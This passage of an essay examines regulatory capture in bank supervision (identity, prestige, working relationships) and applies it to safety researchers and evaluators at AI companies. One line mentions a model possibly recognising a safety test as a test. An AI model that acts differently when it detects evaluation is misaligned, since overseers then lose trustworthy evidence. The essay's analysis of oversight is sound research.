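Group loyalty can also make people stricter. People sometimes judge an offender from their own group more harshly than they would judge an outsider, a pattern that José Marques and his colleagues described in 1988 as the black sheep effect. *Judging offences* (Scheepens, 2013) contrasts this effect with the expectation of leniency. One way to reconcile the two findings is that members give each other the benefit of the doubt while guilt is uncertain, but condemn the offender once the offence is clear enough to disgrace the whole group. If so, group identity would most protect a bank, or an AI model, when the evidence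 against it was ambiguous.

### Identity in an economist's terms

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton put identity into the standard economic account of choice in "Economics and Identity" (2000). They wrote a person's utility, meaning how well off she is by her own lights, as:

U = U(own actions, others' actions, identity)

The first two terms, already familiar to economists, are what a person gains or loses from her own actions and from other people's. The third is the satisfaction or discomfort she gets from her sense of who she is. In Kwak's summary, it depends on the status of the group she identifies with, how closely she resembles its ideal member, and how well her own and other people's actions match what she expects of the group. Her actions therefore affect her both through their ordinary results and through what they imply about her. Other people's actions can also affect her in both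 ways, so a member may resent a colleague's disloyalty even when it does her no other harm.

Suppose a reviewer at an AI company is deciding whether to object to the release of a model. (All the numbers here are invented.) She assigns 5 to objecting, because it might prevent some harm, and −2 to the friction she expects with colleagues. If her identity were not at stake, objecting would be worth 3 to her and she would do it. Her identity can change that total even if the danger and her pay stay the same. If she thinks of herself above all as a member of the company, and feels that members do not hold up a release, objecting is worth 4 less to her, for a total of −1, and she keeps quiet. If she thinks of herself as an independent guardian of the public, objecting is what such a person does, so it is worth 4 more, for a total of 7.

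Most people would feel some of each. If *w* is the share of her that thinks as a company member, and the rest thinks as a guardian, then objecting is worth 3 − 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 7 − 8*w*. She objects if *w* is below seven-eighths. If the evidence of danger is weaker, so that objecting is worth only 3 to begin with, the total falls to 5 − 8*w*, and she objects only if *w* is below five-eighths. A reviewer with a fairly strong attachment to the company would therefore object to an obvious danger but not to a doubtful one.

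The model has two weaknesses as an account of capture. First, it can explain any behaviour if researchers choose the size of the identity term afterwards, so it is informative only where they measure identity independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Second, it explains silence better than belief. The reviewer who arrives at −1 may still know that the AI model is dangerous and choose not to say so. She is cognitively captured only if something changes what she thinks, which misplaced trust in colleagues or a wish to believe that her silence was justified could do.

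### How bank regulators saw themselves

Kwak distinguishes two ways identity can influence a regulator. One is that she may identify with a party to a dispute, such as credit card issuers or their customers. Often she really identifies with the party's representatives, since those are the people she meets. Kwak doubts that this leads to much conscious favouritism, but he expects it to affect whose information she trusts.

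A regulator's view of her own role also affects which arguments she trusts. One official may see herself as an economically sophisticated steward of efficient markets, another as the defender of the "little guy" against big corporations. Both may want ordinary people to be better off. But when a bank argues that treating late fees as interest will make credit cheaper overall, the first official will find the argument more congenial, even if she doesn't like bankers or know any, because accepting it fits how she sees herself.

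The agencies themselves made the steward's role the easier one to adopt. Before 2010, the four main federal bank regulators were responsible for goals such as low inflation, a solvent deposit insurance fund and sound banks. None of them had consumer protection as its primary task, and the prevailing theory was that competition would protect consumers. As a result, few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

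Kwak's best illustration is the examiner who, during a visit by the new consumer bureau, told a bank executive "No, I'm one of you" and then named the regulatory agency he or she worked for. The examiner and the visitors were all federal officials overseeing the same bank, yet the examiner counted the bank's staff as "us" and the visitors as "them". The remark is good evidence of how one person grouped the people in the room. However, it may have meant little more than "I work in this building", and Kwak does not claim that this examiner went easy on the bank.

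He also quotes the law professor Jonathan Macey, who wrote that the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission "identified with the market participants they were ostensibly regulating". Macey inferred this from the commission's failure to pursue scandals that New York's attorney general took up, so it would be circular to use the staff's identification to explain that failure. Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz doubt that officials' sympathies matter so much. Writing about environmental regulators, they argued that agency staff are motivated mostly by career advancement, pride in good work and professional norms.

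### What Dutch supervisors reported

Veltrop and de Haan measured both sympathies and professional pride. They sent an anonymous survey to all supervisors of financial firms at two Dutch agencies: De Nederlandsche Bank, which oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten, which oversees their conduct. Both researchers had posts at De Nederlandsche Bank. Their analysis covers 254 supervisors, who had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial industry before joining their agency.

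The supervisors rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Six statements were about the financial sector, such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and four were about the profession, such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match the answers to managers' assessments. Instead, they asked each supervisor to predict how her boss would rate her on, for example, completing her duties.

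On average, the supervisors scored 3.22 for identification with the sector, which is on the "disagree" side of the scale. They scored 4.47 for identification with the profession and 4.83 for identification with their own agency. The study tests whether supervisors who identified more with the sector did their jobs less well.

Its main results are standardised regression coefficients. Each gives the difference in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in another when the remaining variables are held equal. Supervisors with more years in the industry identified with it more strongly (0.18), but the effect was small, since about six more years went with an increase of less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. Supervisors who identified more strongly with the industry rated their own performance lower (−0.17, or −0.20 once the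 researchers allowed the effect to vary with professional identity).

The simple correlation between identification with the sector and performance was only −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The larger figure emerges because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and those who identified with their profession rated their performance higher (0.22). Taking account of this overlap is enough to produce nearly the whole coefficient:

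(−0.05 − 0.22 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.16

Identification with the sector predicts worse self-rated performance only among supervisors with equally strong professional identities. That comparison is legitimate, and probably the right one for the theory. But a manager who ranked staff only by their identification with the sector would have learned almost nothing about how they rated their own performance.

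The finding of most practical interest is that professional identity weakened the negative relation between supervisors' identification with the sector and their self-reported performance. Veltrop and de Haan had expected this, and the interaction between the two identities had a coefficient of 0.17. For supervisors whose professional identity was one standard deviation below average, the relation was −0.20 − 0.17, or −0.37. For those one standard deviation above, it was −0.20 + 0.17, or −0.03, which is close to zero. Supervisors could identify with the banks and still report doing their job properly, provided they also identified as supervisors.

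The link between industry experience and performance through sector identification showed the same pattern. Among supervisors with a weak professional identity, each additional standard deviation of industry experience was associated with 0.07 lower performance through this link (95% confidence interval −0.14 to −0.02). Among those with a strong professional identity, the estimate was −0.01 and the interval included zero.

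Supervisors may bring their sympathies for the industry with them or acquire them on the job. Veltrop and de Haan conclude in their discussion that identification with the industry does not depend on how long a person has worked at the agency. But in their regression, years as a supervisor has a positive coefficient of 0.14, which is significant at the 5% level and not much smaller than the coefficient for years in the industry. The raw correlation, 0.12, falls just short of significance. These results weakly support Buiter's osmosis, but they could equally be a product of attrition, if the supervisors who felt least in common with banks had left sooner.

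The largest limitation is the measure of performance. Supervisors rated themselves 6.06 out of 7 on average, which left little room for good ones to stand out. Among those willing to disclose their formal annual evaluation, the correlation between self-rating and evaluation was only 0.17. A supervisor may also perform poorly because she is slow or disorganised, not because she is lenient. In a thoroughly captured agency, the measure would not detect leniency at all, because a lenient supervisor would know that her boss was pleased with her and would rate herself highly.

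In surveys of this kind, a person's mood or self-image can also influence all her answers and create correlations between them. Veltrop and de Haan reply that such a bias cannot produce an interaction and tends to hide one. This is a fair point, and it makes the protective role of professional identity, which is an interaction, a sturdier finding than the harm done by sector identification. Their other defence is less convincing. They used years in the industry as an instrument, a source of variation meant to isolate the causal effect of identification. That works only if experience in the industry affects performance through identification alone, but the agencies hire people from the industry because the experience teaches them other things.

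The later paper, *Supervising Your In-Group?* by Veltrop and colleagues (2026), addresses the most serious of these problems by studying leniency itself. It combines an experiment with a survey of supervisors, again at two Dutch agencies. It concludes that identification with the financial sector leads to lenient supervision, that experience in the sector fosters leniency indirectly by strengthening this identification, and that the indirect effect is weaker for supervisors with a strong professional identity. The agreement with the earlier survey is encouraging, but the two papers share a lead author, a country and a theory, so the later one is less independent than a replication by sceptics would be. The link from past career to leniency also still depends on comparing people who chose different careers, because an experimenter cannot assign people to work in a bank for ten years.

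It is unclear how much this kind of leniency matters to the banks. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, found that 40% of the executives on the boards of Europe's national supervisors had worked in finance. Appointing such people generally did not affect banks' valuations, capital or growth, except that a bank's valuation rose briefly when one of its own former employees joined the board directly responsible for it. This does not contradict the Dutch findings, because board members are not closely involved in examinations and supervisors may be lenient in ways that do not show up in a bank's accounts. But if identification with finance seriously weakened supervision, one might have expected these appointments to have some lasting effect on the banks.

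Records of actual decisions would be better evidence than questionnaires or share prices. American law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals, and *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* uses this to compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. Because the banks are the same, the difference must come largely from the supervisors and their agencies. The comparison shows that leniency can be measured, but not whether it comes from identity or from a state agency's concern for local jobs or its own income. A study that combined such records with the Dutch questions about identity would be much more persuasive than either alone.

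The idea also appears in research outside banking. In *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, Park, Lee and Hahl (2025) study private firms that inspect other companies for compliance. They argue that inspectors give unwarranted trust to clients who resemble them, and they too see the inspectors' professionalism as a counterweight. In some ways, these inspectors resemble outside evaluators of AI models more than civil servants do.

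### The identities open to safety staff

A safety researcher at a frontier AI company can see herself as an employee, a member of a research field, or a guardian of the public. The evidence from finance suggests that it matters which of these identities is strongest when she reads an ambiguous test result. Everything beyond that is inference, and it has to allow for a difference between her situation and that of the Dutch supervisors.

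Dutch bank supervisors who identified with their agency rated their own performance slightly higher. They were attached to an institution whose task was to check the banks. A safety researcher who identifies with her employer is siding with the company whose models she is supposed to judge, so ordinary loyalty carries a risk for her that it did not carry for the supervisors.

Companies also have a good reason to encourage that loyalty. In a later book that Kwak cites, Akerlof and Kranton argue that workers who feel like insiders work harder than their pay alone would explain, so a firm gains by making them feel that way. An AI company that holds retreats and tells its staff they are part of something important may only want them to work hard. But if its reviewers come to trust the builders too readily as a result, the company will have unintentionally created one of the conditions for capture.

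AI companies describe their missions to staff in ways that blur the difference between serving the company and protecting humanity. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic has asked its employees to "put the mission first". A researcher who accepts the mission can feel that being loyal to her employer also protects humanity, and she may never notice a conflict between the two.

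In the worked example, the company identity discouraged objecting and the guardian identity encouraged it. The mission could reverse either effect. If staff believe that a good member of the company stops a dangerous release, company identity encourages objecting. The black sheep effect suggests that a researcher might even judge her own company more severely than a rival. But if staff believe that humanity is safer when their company stays ahead of less careful rivals, delaying a release looks like a failure of guardianship, and even a researcher who cares only about the public will hesitate to object. It is therefore important to find out what a company's staff think a good member does when the results are unclear, because how strongly they identify with the company is less informative without that.

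For AI safety researchers, belonging to a research field seems to be the nearest equivalent to the professional identity that protected the Dutch supervisors. But Veltrop and de Haan expected that identity to protect supervisors because the profession's demands conflicted with the industry's. AI safety researchers have no licence and no professional body that could expel them, and many of the best-known work for the companies whose models need checking. Identifying strongly with the field might therefore bring a researcher closer to the companies' outlook. It would protect her judgement to the extent that the field had norms a company might find inconvenient, such as publishing unwelcome results or refusing to call a model safe on the basis of a test that the model may have recognised as a test.

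Guardianship of the public has the opposite problem, because its demands are clear enough but it is hard to feel like a member of a group that includes everybody. In *Taking Identity Seriously*, Coban (2016) points out that bankers and their regulators share an identity with the rest of society as taxpayers, who pay when a bank has to be rescued. He argues that neither bankers nor regulators manage to balance this identity with their occupational ones. This is not surprising, since they don't socialize with people as fellow taxpayers. Safety researchers likewise have little contact with the public compared with their daily contact with colleagues.

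According to the theory, people act on whichever identity the situation makes salient, which usually depends on whom they are comparing themselves with. Safety staff would therefore identify with their team when arguing with a product team about a launch date, but would be more likely to identify with the company when discussing a reckless competitor or just after a hostile newspaper article has come out. They should be most independent in internal disputes and least independent when they feel the company is under attack, which may well be when outsiders most want their candid opinion. Nobody has tested this prediction, and even the general claim that a brief reminder can switch people from one identity to another is less secure than it once seemed. Kwak cites a 1999 experiment in which Asian-American women performed differently on a mathematics test depending on whether researchers had reminded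 them of their ethnicity or their sex, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results.

Outside evaluators do not start out with an employee's identity, but they can still come to identify with a company. In *Engaged Onlooking*, Neville, Haslam and colleagues (2025) studied whether outside observers condone or condemn corruption in real organisations, and found that this depended partly on the observers' identification with the organisation. An evaluator who admires a company for letting her in may be in a similar position. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators in their offices. These evaluators will be placed much like on-site bank examiners, and may soon start calling the company "we".

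Researchers could test some of this directly. They could recruit safety staff from several companies and show them the same ambiguous test results, telling a random half that the model came from their own employer and the other half that it came from a rival. If both halves judged the model equally dangerous, that would be strong evidence against the identity explanation. If those told it was their employer's model judged it less dangerous, pay could still be the cause, since most of them own shares in their employer. To separate pay from identity, the researchers could add evaluators and academics who hold no shares, and vary whether participants first answered questions about their company or about their field. Experiments on related questions already use such methods. *Misconduct reporting and identity* (2026) describes an online trial with about 2,400 participants that manipulated team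 identity, again using Klee and Kandinsky, to see how it affects employees' decisions to report misconduct.

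## Status and the adoption of prestigious ideas

A bank supervisor who feels she has nothing in common with bankers may still be impressed by them. Kwak describes two ways this could change her opinions. She may defer to bankers, assuming that people of such standing must know best. Or she may want some of that standing herself, and adopt their opinions because doing so makes her feel more like them. Deference should weaken once she finds out that the banker knows little about the subject, but an opinion she adopted for prestige can survive that discovery as long as it still impresses the people she wants to impress.

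### Gold stars and turtle hunters

Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel created status in the laboratory in "The Economic Value of Status" (1998), one of the experiments Kwak relies on. They gave participants a trivia quiz and then divided them into "stars" and "no-stars". Participants thought the stars had scored better, but the assignment was effectively random. They then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers offered more to stars than to no-stars. Kwak acknowledges that proposers may have thought stars deserved more, or would be quicker to refuse a low offer. Even then, supposed trivia scores would have influenced behaviour in a matter unrelated to trivia.

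Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001), in *Status in Markets*, designed a market in which several prices could balance supply and demand, which left room for status to influence the outcome. The higher-status side got the larger share of the gains from trade. The effect was stronger when the experimenters assigned status openly at random than when they based it on a quiz, so deference to ability cannot explain it. Clingingsmith and Sheremeta (2017), in *Status and Economic Rent*, found nearly the opposite. Investors in their experiment saw each worker's status and past performance before deciding how much to invest. Higher-status workers attracted more money if they had earned their status by performance, but not if they had received it at random. People may therefore disregard randomly assigned status in some settings but not in others.

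Kwak's theory is about people copying their superiors, and Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, tested imitation directly. They recruited 96 people for eight sessions of twelve and made half the people in each session stars based on a single numerical quiz answer. The largest numbers won in some sessions and the smallest in others, so star status did not reflect merit. Each star came to the front to receive a ribbon and a shiny black folder with a gold star on it, and everyone applauded. The others got plain yellow folders and sat at the back.

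The experimenters paired stars with no-stars for twelve rounds, changing the pairs each round. Each player could take $1 or give, which paid both players 75 cents. The second player saw the first player's choice before choosing. Giving always cost the giver 25 cents, so a purely selfish second player would never do it. No-stars gave 45% of the time after a star gave first, while stars gave only 30% of the time after a no-star did. Players who went first seemed to expect this, since stars gave in 55% of rounds and no-stars in 33%. Total giving was 80% higher when the stars went first.

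The difference in total giving is fairly convincing, but the difference in imitation is less so. Its one-sided p-value is 0.079, so a gap at least that large would appear about one time in thirteen if status made no difference. Kumru and Vesterlund think followers copied stars because they wanted to associate themselves with them, not because they thought stars were better players. They point out that the game was too simple for anyone to need advice, and that followers were no more likely to copy a star's refusal to give than a no-star's. The second argument is weak because hardly anyone gave after a refusal in either case, so the two rates could not have differed much. In the exit survey, only one participant mentioned the stars when explaining these choices, although several asked whether they could keep their ribbons.

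Some support comes from outside the laboratory. Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich (2017) followed a person asking for donations on Cologne's streetcars. Passengers were more likely to give if someone else had given first, especially if that donor appeared to have high social status. People also pay for status directly. *Status Goods* reports a field experiment in which 21.0% of customers accepted a platinum card, while 13.7% accepted the same benefits at the same price without the card.

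These experiments all measured what people did with money, and none showed that anyone's beliefs had changed. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001), a paper by two anthropologists, proposes a theory of why status should affect beliefs too. A learner does best by copying the most skilful people, but skill is hard to judge, since even a good hunter may come home with nothing for days. It is easier to see whom other people watch, listen to and try to please, so learners treat this attention as a sign of skill and offer deference in return for being near the admired person. They also cannot tell which of that person's habits lead to success, so they copy many of them, including useless ones.

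People with prestige in one field can gain influence in unrelated ones. Kwak borrows the example of a society in which people listen to great turtle hunters more than to others on public affairs, although skill at hunting turtles doesn't indicate political judgement. An initial mistake about whom to follow can also grow. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) describes a snowball effect in which people follow whomever they see others following, though the researchers note that this can be useful if the influential person is well informed.

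The evidence for spillover is mixed. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) points out that Henrich and Gil-White contradict themselves, because they also describe prestige as specific to a subject. In one study it reviews, children of three and four preferred the food or objects that a prestigious adult preferred, but her choice of food did not influence their choice of objects, or the reverse. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019) found that prestige in such groups was unrelated to knowledge of the task, which suggests that the people others look up to are often not the most knowledgeable.

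A study of art, also in Jiménez and Mesoudi's review, suggests that expertise may not protect people against the influence of prestige. Laypeople judged portraits mainly by how attractive the faces were, and hardly cared whether the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Art experts, who were part of the museum's world, liked the pictures more when the researchers told them that the museum owned them. No objective test could show which portrait was better.

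### What made finance impressive

Kwak attributes finance's status before the crisis to its wealth, glamour and academic pedigree. Regulators in Washington and New York could see how much bankers earned, and the press usually treated finance as a model of the knowledge economy. Bankers also used their money to gain other kinds of status. Sanford Weill, the creator of Citigroup, gave several hundred million dollars to Cornell University, which named its medical school after him, and he chaired the board of Carnegie Hall.

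The glamour of finance came partly from works that were ambivalent about it. *The Bonfire of the Vanities*, *Wall Street* and *Liar's Poker* made banking look rich and exciting, even though they did not flatter bankers. Unlike film stardom, a banking career had been a realistic option for an agency lawyer, and some of his classmates had taken it. At the peak, financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work.

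By the 1990s financial economics had become a branch of applied mathematics, and its leading figures included Nobel laureates who favoured efficient markets and financial innovation. This pedigree matters most to Johnson and Kwak's claim that belief in free finance became "cultural capital". The term comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that taste is a more lasting mark of class than wealth because nobody can simply buy it. Opinions can serve the same purpose. Officials could show that they had kept up with modern finance by saying that derivatives markets could regulate themselves, and they risked sounding out of date if they wanted the old limits back. If Johnson and Kwak are right, officials could have spread the belief by trying to impress one another, even when no bankers were present.

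In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak described something close to the turtle hunter's influence. He said Americans tend to assume that someone who has made a fortune at one thing must have valid opinions about other things. The same article quotes a report by David Beim of Columbia University, whom the New York Fed asked in 2009 to investigate its supervision. Beim wrote that a number of people there believed supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and had looked for problems less aggressively as a result. This inside testimony is valuable, but it does not establish why supervisors deferred. A supervisor may defer because bankers impress her, because she dislikes arguments or because her superiors expect it.

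### A measure of risk that could read zero

Value-at-risk, a statistical measure of how much a bank might lose, was one prestigious idea that supervisors accepted. A position's 99% value-at-risk is the loss it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding over a given period. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed to let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses.

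Suppose a position has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its chance of losing anything is below 1%, so its 99% value-at-risk is zero. Neither the average loss of $500,000 nor the worst loss of $100 million affects this measure. The Basel rules multiplied a bank's value-at-risk by at least three as a margin of safety, but this adds nothing when the value-at-risk is zero.

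The bank could triple the bet, so that it had a 0.5% chance of losing $300 million, and its value-at-risk would still be zero. Now suppose it takes three independent positions instead, each with a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is:

1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.49%

This is above 1%, so the bank's value-at-risk jumps to $100 million. Both banks lose $1.5 million on average, but the bank with three separate positions has about one chance in eight million of losing the full $300 million, while the bank with a single large position has one chance in 200. The measure makes the more dangerous bank look safer, which gives a bank that wants to hold less capital a reason to choose the more dangerous bet.

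A supervisor could accept value-at-risk for good reasons. The older capital rules were crude. One that Kwak cites treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. The new models took account of what a bank actually held and described ordinary daily losses reasonably well. But status would have made the models' weakness harder to raise. A supervisor would have had to tell people with doctorates in mathematics that their model failed on an example she could work out by hand, and she might well have suspected that she had missed something. By accepting the model, she avoided the risk of embarrassment and looked up to date.

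Philippe Artzner and three colleagues published a mathematical account of the flaw in 1999, but the Basel Committee did not adopt a replacement, expected shortfall, until 2016. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For the original position this is $20 million, because a fifth of those cases lose $100 million and the rest lose nothing. Deference to the experts who had promoted value-at-risk could help explain the delay, but so could the slowness of international committees and the fact that value-at-risk is easier to check against a bank's actual losses.

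### Rajan's warning in 2005

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned about positions of this kind at the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2005, three years before Buiter caused offence there. The symposium was Alan Greenspan's last as chairman of the Fed, and the organisers had devoted it to his legacy. Rajan had expected to write that financial innovation had made the world safer, but he changed his mind as he worked on the paper. He argued that pay in finance encouraged managers to copy one another in taking risks that brought steady returns and a small chance of disaster. If the disaster came, he said, banks might stop lending to each other.

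Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, gave the formal response and defended the prevailing view that new financial instruments had made the system more resilient by spreading risk. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided. Blinder was one of the few who spoke up for Rajan. In his book *Fault Lines* (2010), Rajan compared himself to "an early Christian who had wandered into a convention of half-starved lions". He wrote that the criticism bothered him less than his critics' apparent failure to notice what was happening in front of them.

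Apart from an unpleasant session, Rajan suffered little for his dissent. He stayed at the Fund until the end of 2006, went back to Chicago and later ran India's central bank. But few people were in a better position to dissent. He was an eminent professor from the university most closely associated with free markets, so it was hard to dismiss him as ignorant of the theory. A junior bank examiner with the same argument would probably not have been invited to speak, and there is no record of how many people shared Rajan's doubts and kept quiet. His critics also had arguments, and they may have been harsh simply because they thought the paper was wrong. To show that status affected their reaction, we would need to know whether they would have taken the same paper more seriously from Greenspan.

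### Whom safety researchers look up to

Researchers at frontier AI companies are highly paid, as bankers were. Pay gives staff a financial interest, but it can also signal status, even for people who own no shares. Kwak told ProMarket that many people think government employees would be earning ten times as much in the private sector if they were really talented. A government tester may half believe this about herself when she disagrees with a company's researchers.

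Computing power determines which experiments a researcher can run. A university scientist may think of a good test but be unable to try it on a large enough model. Company staff also see new models before the public does, and outsiders cannot easily contradict claims about a model they have not used. The companies' publications bring academic prestige as well. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins.

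These advantages differ from Weill's seat at Carnegie Hall because most of them also bring relevant knowledge. A banker's wealth was poor evidence that deregulation was wise, but someone who has spent a month testing an unreleased model knows things about it that others do not. This makes it harder to tell whether an outsider defers to the tester's knowledge or to the tester's position.

AI also has prestigious people on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Yoshua Bengio are among the most cited scientists in the field, and both have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. A safety researcher who adopted the views of eminent people could become more alarmed than her employer. Status should draw her towards the company's view only if the people she most admires work there, or if she discounts famous critics because they no longer see the newest models.

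Judging the claims that make up the employer's outlook takes different kinds of expertise. Company researchers are well placed to judge whether safety work needs more powerful models. They also know a great deal about whether present safety methods are adequate, though making a model capable takes different skills from showing that it is safe. But predicting whether rivals would carry on if one company slowed down takes knowledge of business and politics. Judging whether a company's own commitments are a sufficient safeguard takes knowledge of institutions, and a historian of bank supervision may do it better than a brilliant engineer. If safety researchers accept the engineer's view on these questions because he is good at training models, his prestige has spilled over into areas outside his expertise, as Henrich and Gil-White predicted.

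No one seems to have studied whether safety researchers do so. Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed status only in relation to policymakers.

Some safety researchers may also adopt opinions to gain status. The belief that serious safety work requires access to the most powerful models is a plausible example of cultural capital. It flatters everyone who has such access, and a newcomer who repeats it sounds like an insider. It may also be true. A researcher who holds it for prestige should care who is listening. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants paid to raise their own output or reduce other people's when their output was public, although neither affected their earnings. If prestige is the motive, safety researchers should endorse the belief more strongly at a conference than in an anonymous survey, whereas if they are deferring to people they think know better, they should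 endorse it equally in both.

### When deference is sound

Company researchers often know the model better than anyone else, and this explains much of the deference they receive without any appeal to status. Henrich and Gil-White thought that people evolved to follow prestigious people because doing so usually helped them learn. An evaluator who never deferred to anyone at the company would make more mistakes.

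If a safety researcher defers to company researchers because they know more, her deference should vary with their knowledge. She should rely on them heavily for information about how they trained a model, and much less for judgments about whether governments could enforce a pause. She should also rely on them less once the company lets her see its data, because she needs their summaries less. Her continued agreement would prove little if the data supported the company, but giving its researchers the benefit of the doubt when the data contradict them would suggest that she is deferring to their status.

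Forecasts would allow a more exact comparison. Company researchers and outsiders could predict the answers to questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether users will find a way around a particular safeguard. An experimenter could then show these forecasts to safety researchers, include the forecasters' names and employers for a random half of the researchers, and let everyone revise their own predictions. If prestige is a good guide, the researchers who saw the names should become more accurate. If they moved towards the company researchers' forecasts and became less accurate, they were giving prestige too much weight. The experiment could include political as well as technical questions, to test whether researchers defer to forecasters outside their expertise. It could not cover catastrophes, because nobody can score those forecasts in time to learn from them.

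People who leave a company can help show whether safety researchers defer to position or to knowledge. A researcher who resigns loses his computing power, his early access to models and his position, but at first he knows as much as he did before. If safety researchers immediately take his technical opinions less seriously, they were probably deferring to his position, whereas a decline over a year or two, as his knowledge goes out of date, would suggest that they were deferring to what he knew. Departures are an imperfect test because a public resignation can make a person famous, and former colleagues may suspect him of a grudge.

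## Working relationships and the cost of objecting

In November 2009 officials at the US Treasury met with financial bloggers, some of whom had criticised the government's rescue of the banks. The Treasury did not pay the guests' expenses, and Kwak notes that their only material benefit was cookies. Yet Steve Randy Waldman, who writes the blog Interfluidity, wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little", because he came away "flattered and grateful" and more sympathetic to the officials.

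Waldman thought most corruption happened this way, because people resist plainly immoral choices but find it harder to do the right thing when it means being unkind to someone they know. Another guest, writing in Naked Capitalism's *Curious Meeting at Treasury Department* (2009), suspected that the officials were being nice in the hope that the bloggers would return the favour. The same guest recalled Waldman telling the officials, about their plan for regulatory reform, "I've read your bill and I think it's terrible." His sympathy did not stop him speaking his mind in the room. He may also have learned something there that justified thinking better of the officials, though he put the change down to having met them.

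Relationships are the third of Kwak's mechanisms, and their influence on a bank supervisor would develop gradually. She sees the same people at the bank every week, and they see her questions and findings. She starts to care what they think of her, as most people do with anyone they meet regularly. Objecting then becomes harder, because it will make the next meeting unpleasant and create work for someone she likes. So she lets a small matter go, or raises it more gently than she had planned.

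So far only her conduct has changed, but her beliefs can change too. If she drops an awkward line of questioning, she never sees the documents that might have confirmed her suspicion, and after a while she has little reason to keep suspecting.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a simpler explanation in 1991, that regulators cooperate with firms because they "seek a conflict-free work life". They called this the most mundane of the plausible explanations. A supervisor who is lenient out of friendship will favour her friends even when they would never complain, whereas one who only wants a quiet life will give way to whoever can make the most trouble for her, who may be her own boss.

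Kwak gives two reasons why relationships usually lead financial regulators to favour the industry, though in principle they could favour consumers as easily. Regulators already share more social networks with bankers and their lawyers than with consumer groups, and only the industry can afford to keep visiting. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations took part when Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but banks and other large companies did most of the visiting once the agencies began to write the detailed rules. Early in 2011 the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, mentioned 475 meetings over the previous five months and thought that more than 90% were probably with large institutions or corporations.

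### Cashiers and the colleagues behind them

The best field evidence Kwak cites for this kind of pressure is *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti 2009), which used scanner records to measure how fast each cashier worked at a large supermarket chain. According to an earlier draft (Mas and Moretti 2006), shifts overlapped only partly, so a cashier's colleagues changed during the day, and the store had fixed the schedule two weeks ahead. Mas and Moretti could therefore compare each cashier's speed just before and just after a faster or slower colleague arrived.

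When a cashier's colleagues were 10% more productive on average, she worked about 1.5% faster. The effect was small, but it appeared in a job where pay depended little on individual speed.

A cashier probably worked harder near a fast colleague either because she could see the colleague and caught her enthusiasm, or because the colleague could see her. Mas and Moretti used the layout of the checkouts to separate the two explanations. Cashiers responded only to colleagues who could see them, and responded more to those whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. Being visible and expecting to meet again both mattered, as Kwak's theory requires.

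The cashiers also had a reason to care how fast their colleagues worked. Customers choose the shortest queue, so one slow cashier means more work for the others. An examiner who insists on another round of questions similarly makes more work for the people who have to answer them.

But social pressure made these cashiers better at their jobs, and the study measured effort rather than opinions. The lesson for supervision is that people adjust to whoever is watching them. An examiner who works among demanding examiners may become stricter, while one who works at a bank spends most of the day in front of bankers and may adjust to them instead.

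Laboratory experiments suggest that people cooperate more when others can see what they do. In a trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who then decides whether to repay that trust. Steven Tadelis found that players were less likely to cooperate when their partners could not see what they had done, and also when it was unclear who had played with whom. The experimenters kept reshuffling the pairs, often anonymously, so players had little reason to build a reputation. In *The Power of Shame and the Rationality of Trust*, Tadelis argues that people behave well partly to avoid the shame of others thinking badly of them.

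Edward Glaeser and three colleagues ran a trust game in 2000 with Harvard students, some of whom knew each other. The first player had $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever he passed on, so his partner received up to $30 to keep or share. Partners returned more when the two had closer social ties. But friends can reward or punish each other after the experiment, so partners may have returned some of the extra money out of prudence.

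Kwak also cites an experiment in which people played more aggressively when their own group was watching and more deferentially when another group was. If this holds outside the laboratory, a supervisor should be tougher on a bank when several of her colleagues are in the room than when she meets the bankers alone.

### What the New York Fed's own staff described

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, is the best-documented example of how hard it can be to object inside a supervisory agency. When David Beim interviewed its staff for his 2009 report, they described both deference to banks and a fear of contradicting their superiors. One said that people who had been shot down a couple of times tended not to try again. Another told him, "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you." A third said, "Within three weeks on the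 job, I saw the capture set in."

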